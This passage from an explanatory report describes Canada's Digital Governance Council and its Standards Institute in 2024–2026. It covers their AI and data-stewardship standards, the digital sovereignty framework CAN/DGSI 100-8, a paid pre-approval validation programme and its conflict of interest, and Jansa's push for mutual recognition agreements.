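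Some of its requirements address problems that a general AI standard could miss. For example, if AI software attributes a scanned letter to the wrong author and archive staff overwrite the original catalogue entry, later historians may have no way to discover the mistake. The standard therefore requires institutions to preserve metadata (information about a record, such as its author and date), provenance and historical context. It also calls for user feedback, audits and staff training, and sets sustainability requirements for choosing and running AI systems.

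### The Council in 2026

Jansa was still chief executive in October 2026, and a notice issued that year lists Kingston as the Institute's executive director. The last firm evidence that Balsillie was chair is the committee chart of May 2024, and it is unclear whether Vermette still chairs the Institute. There is no current count of members. The 2024 charter set the annual fee at $20,000 plus tax, the same as the 2019 price implied by a federal contract.

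By December 2026 the Digital Governance Standards Institute had two national standards on AI, CAN/DGSI 101:2025 and CAN/DGSI 128:2025. It also maintained DGSI/WA 126, a workshop agreement without the status of a national standard, which sets baseline requirements for companies that sell AI systems to financial institutions. In *DGSI/WA 126 Remains Relevant to Financial Institutions and AI/ML Vendors*, the Institute announced that a review had left the agreement unchanged and that the next review would follow in three years, a long interval given how fast AI products are changing.

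In 2026 the Digital Governance Standards Institute also revised CAN/DGSI 100-7, its standard on responsible data stewardship, to recognize that AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) may sometimes do a data steward's work. The Institute explained the change in *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada*.

The Council's main public theme by then was digital sovereignty, or Canada's control over the technology and data it depends on. Its *Digital sovereignty and economic security* argues that storing data in Canada is not enough, and that an organization must also know who can "access, operate, alter or withdraw" the systems it uses. For example, a hospital might keep its records in Montreal with a cloud company whose foreign parent must obey another country's courts, so some decisions about those records might be made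 outside Canada.

The title of the relevant standard, CAN/DGSI 100-8, reflects the change of emphasis. In 2024 it was a framework for "geo-residency" (where data is kept) "and sovereignty". The second edition, published in 2026, is a framework for "digital sovereignty" with a new assessment method and more guidance on AI, according to Lexpert's *DGSI expands guidance for emerging technologies in revised national standard*. The new edition sets out how to classify digital assets, identify threats and risks from foreign jurisdictions, and choose ways to reduce them.

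The Council was selling reviews against the "final draft" before that text was final, through its *SovereignReady Validation and Verification Program*, again for $250 to $750. A client could have paid for a review against requirements that later changed. The Council also had a commercial reason to want the draft approved without major changes, the kind of pressure a separate Institute was supposed to resist.

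According to the Digital Governance Council's *Charting Canada’s Digital Future*, Jansa called for Canadian standards and resilient infrastructure during the trade tensions with the United States, but also for more mutual recognition agreements, in which countries accept each other's assessments. In November 2025, *Digital Trust and Interoperability Standards and Approaches in Canada* (Jansa, 2025) described a workshop where Canadian and European participants had discussed such recognition for digital credentials. The two aims are compatible because a country with credible standards and assessors of its own has something to offer in a negotiation. But the plan depends on other governments accepting Canadian assessments, which the Council cannot secure alone.

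On October 30, 2026, the trade publication The Wire Report ran an interview with Jansa about digital sovereignty. In *Q&A*, Legree (2026) introduced Jansa's approach as the advice one might give a young hockey player who won't pass the puck, which is to work as a team. The Council similarly plans to bring executives together, connect policy with procurement, maintain the standard and help organizations show that they follow it. This process can reveal that a hospital relies on a foreign cloud provider, but the hospital will still need an affordable alternative before it can leave.
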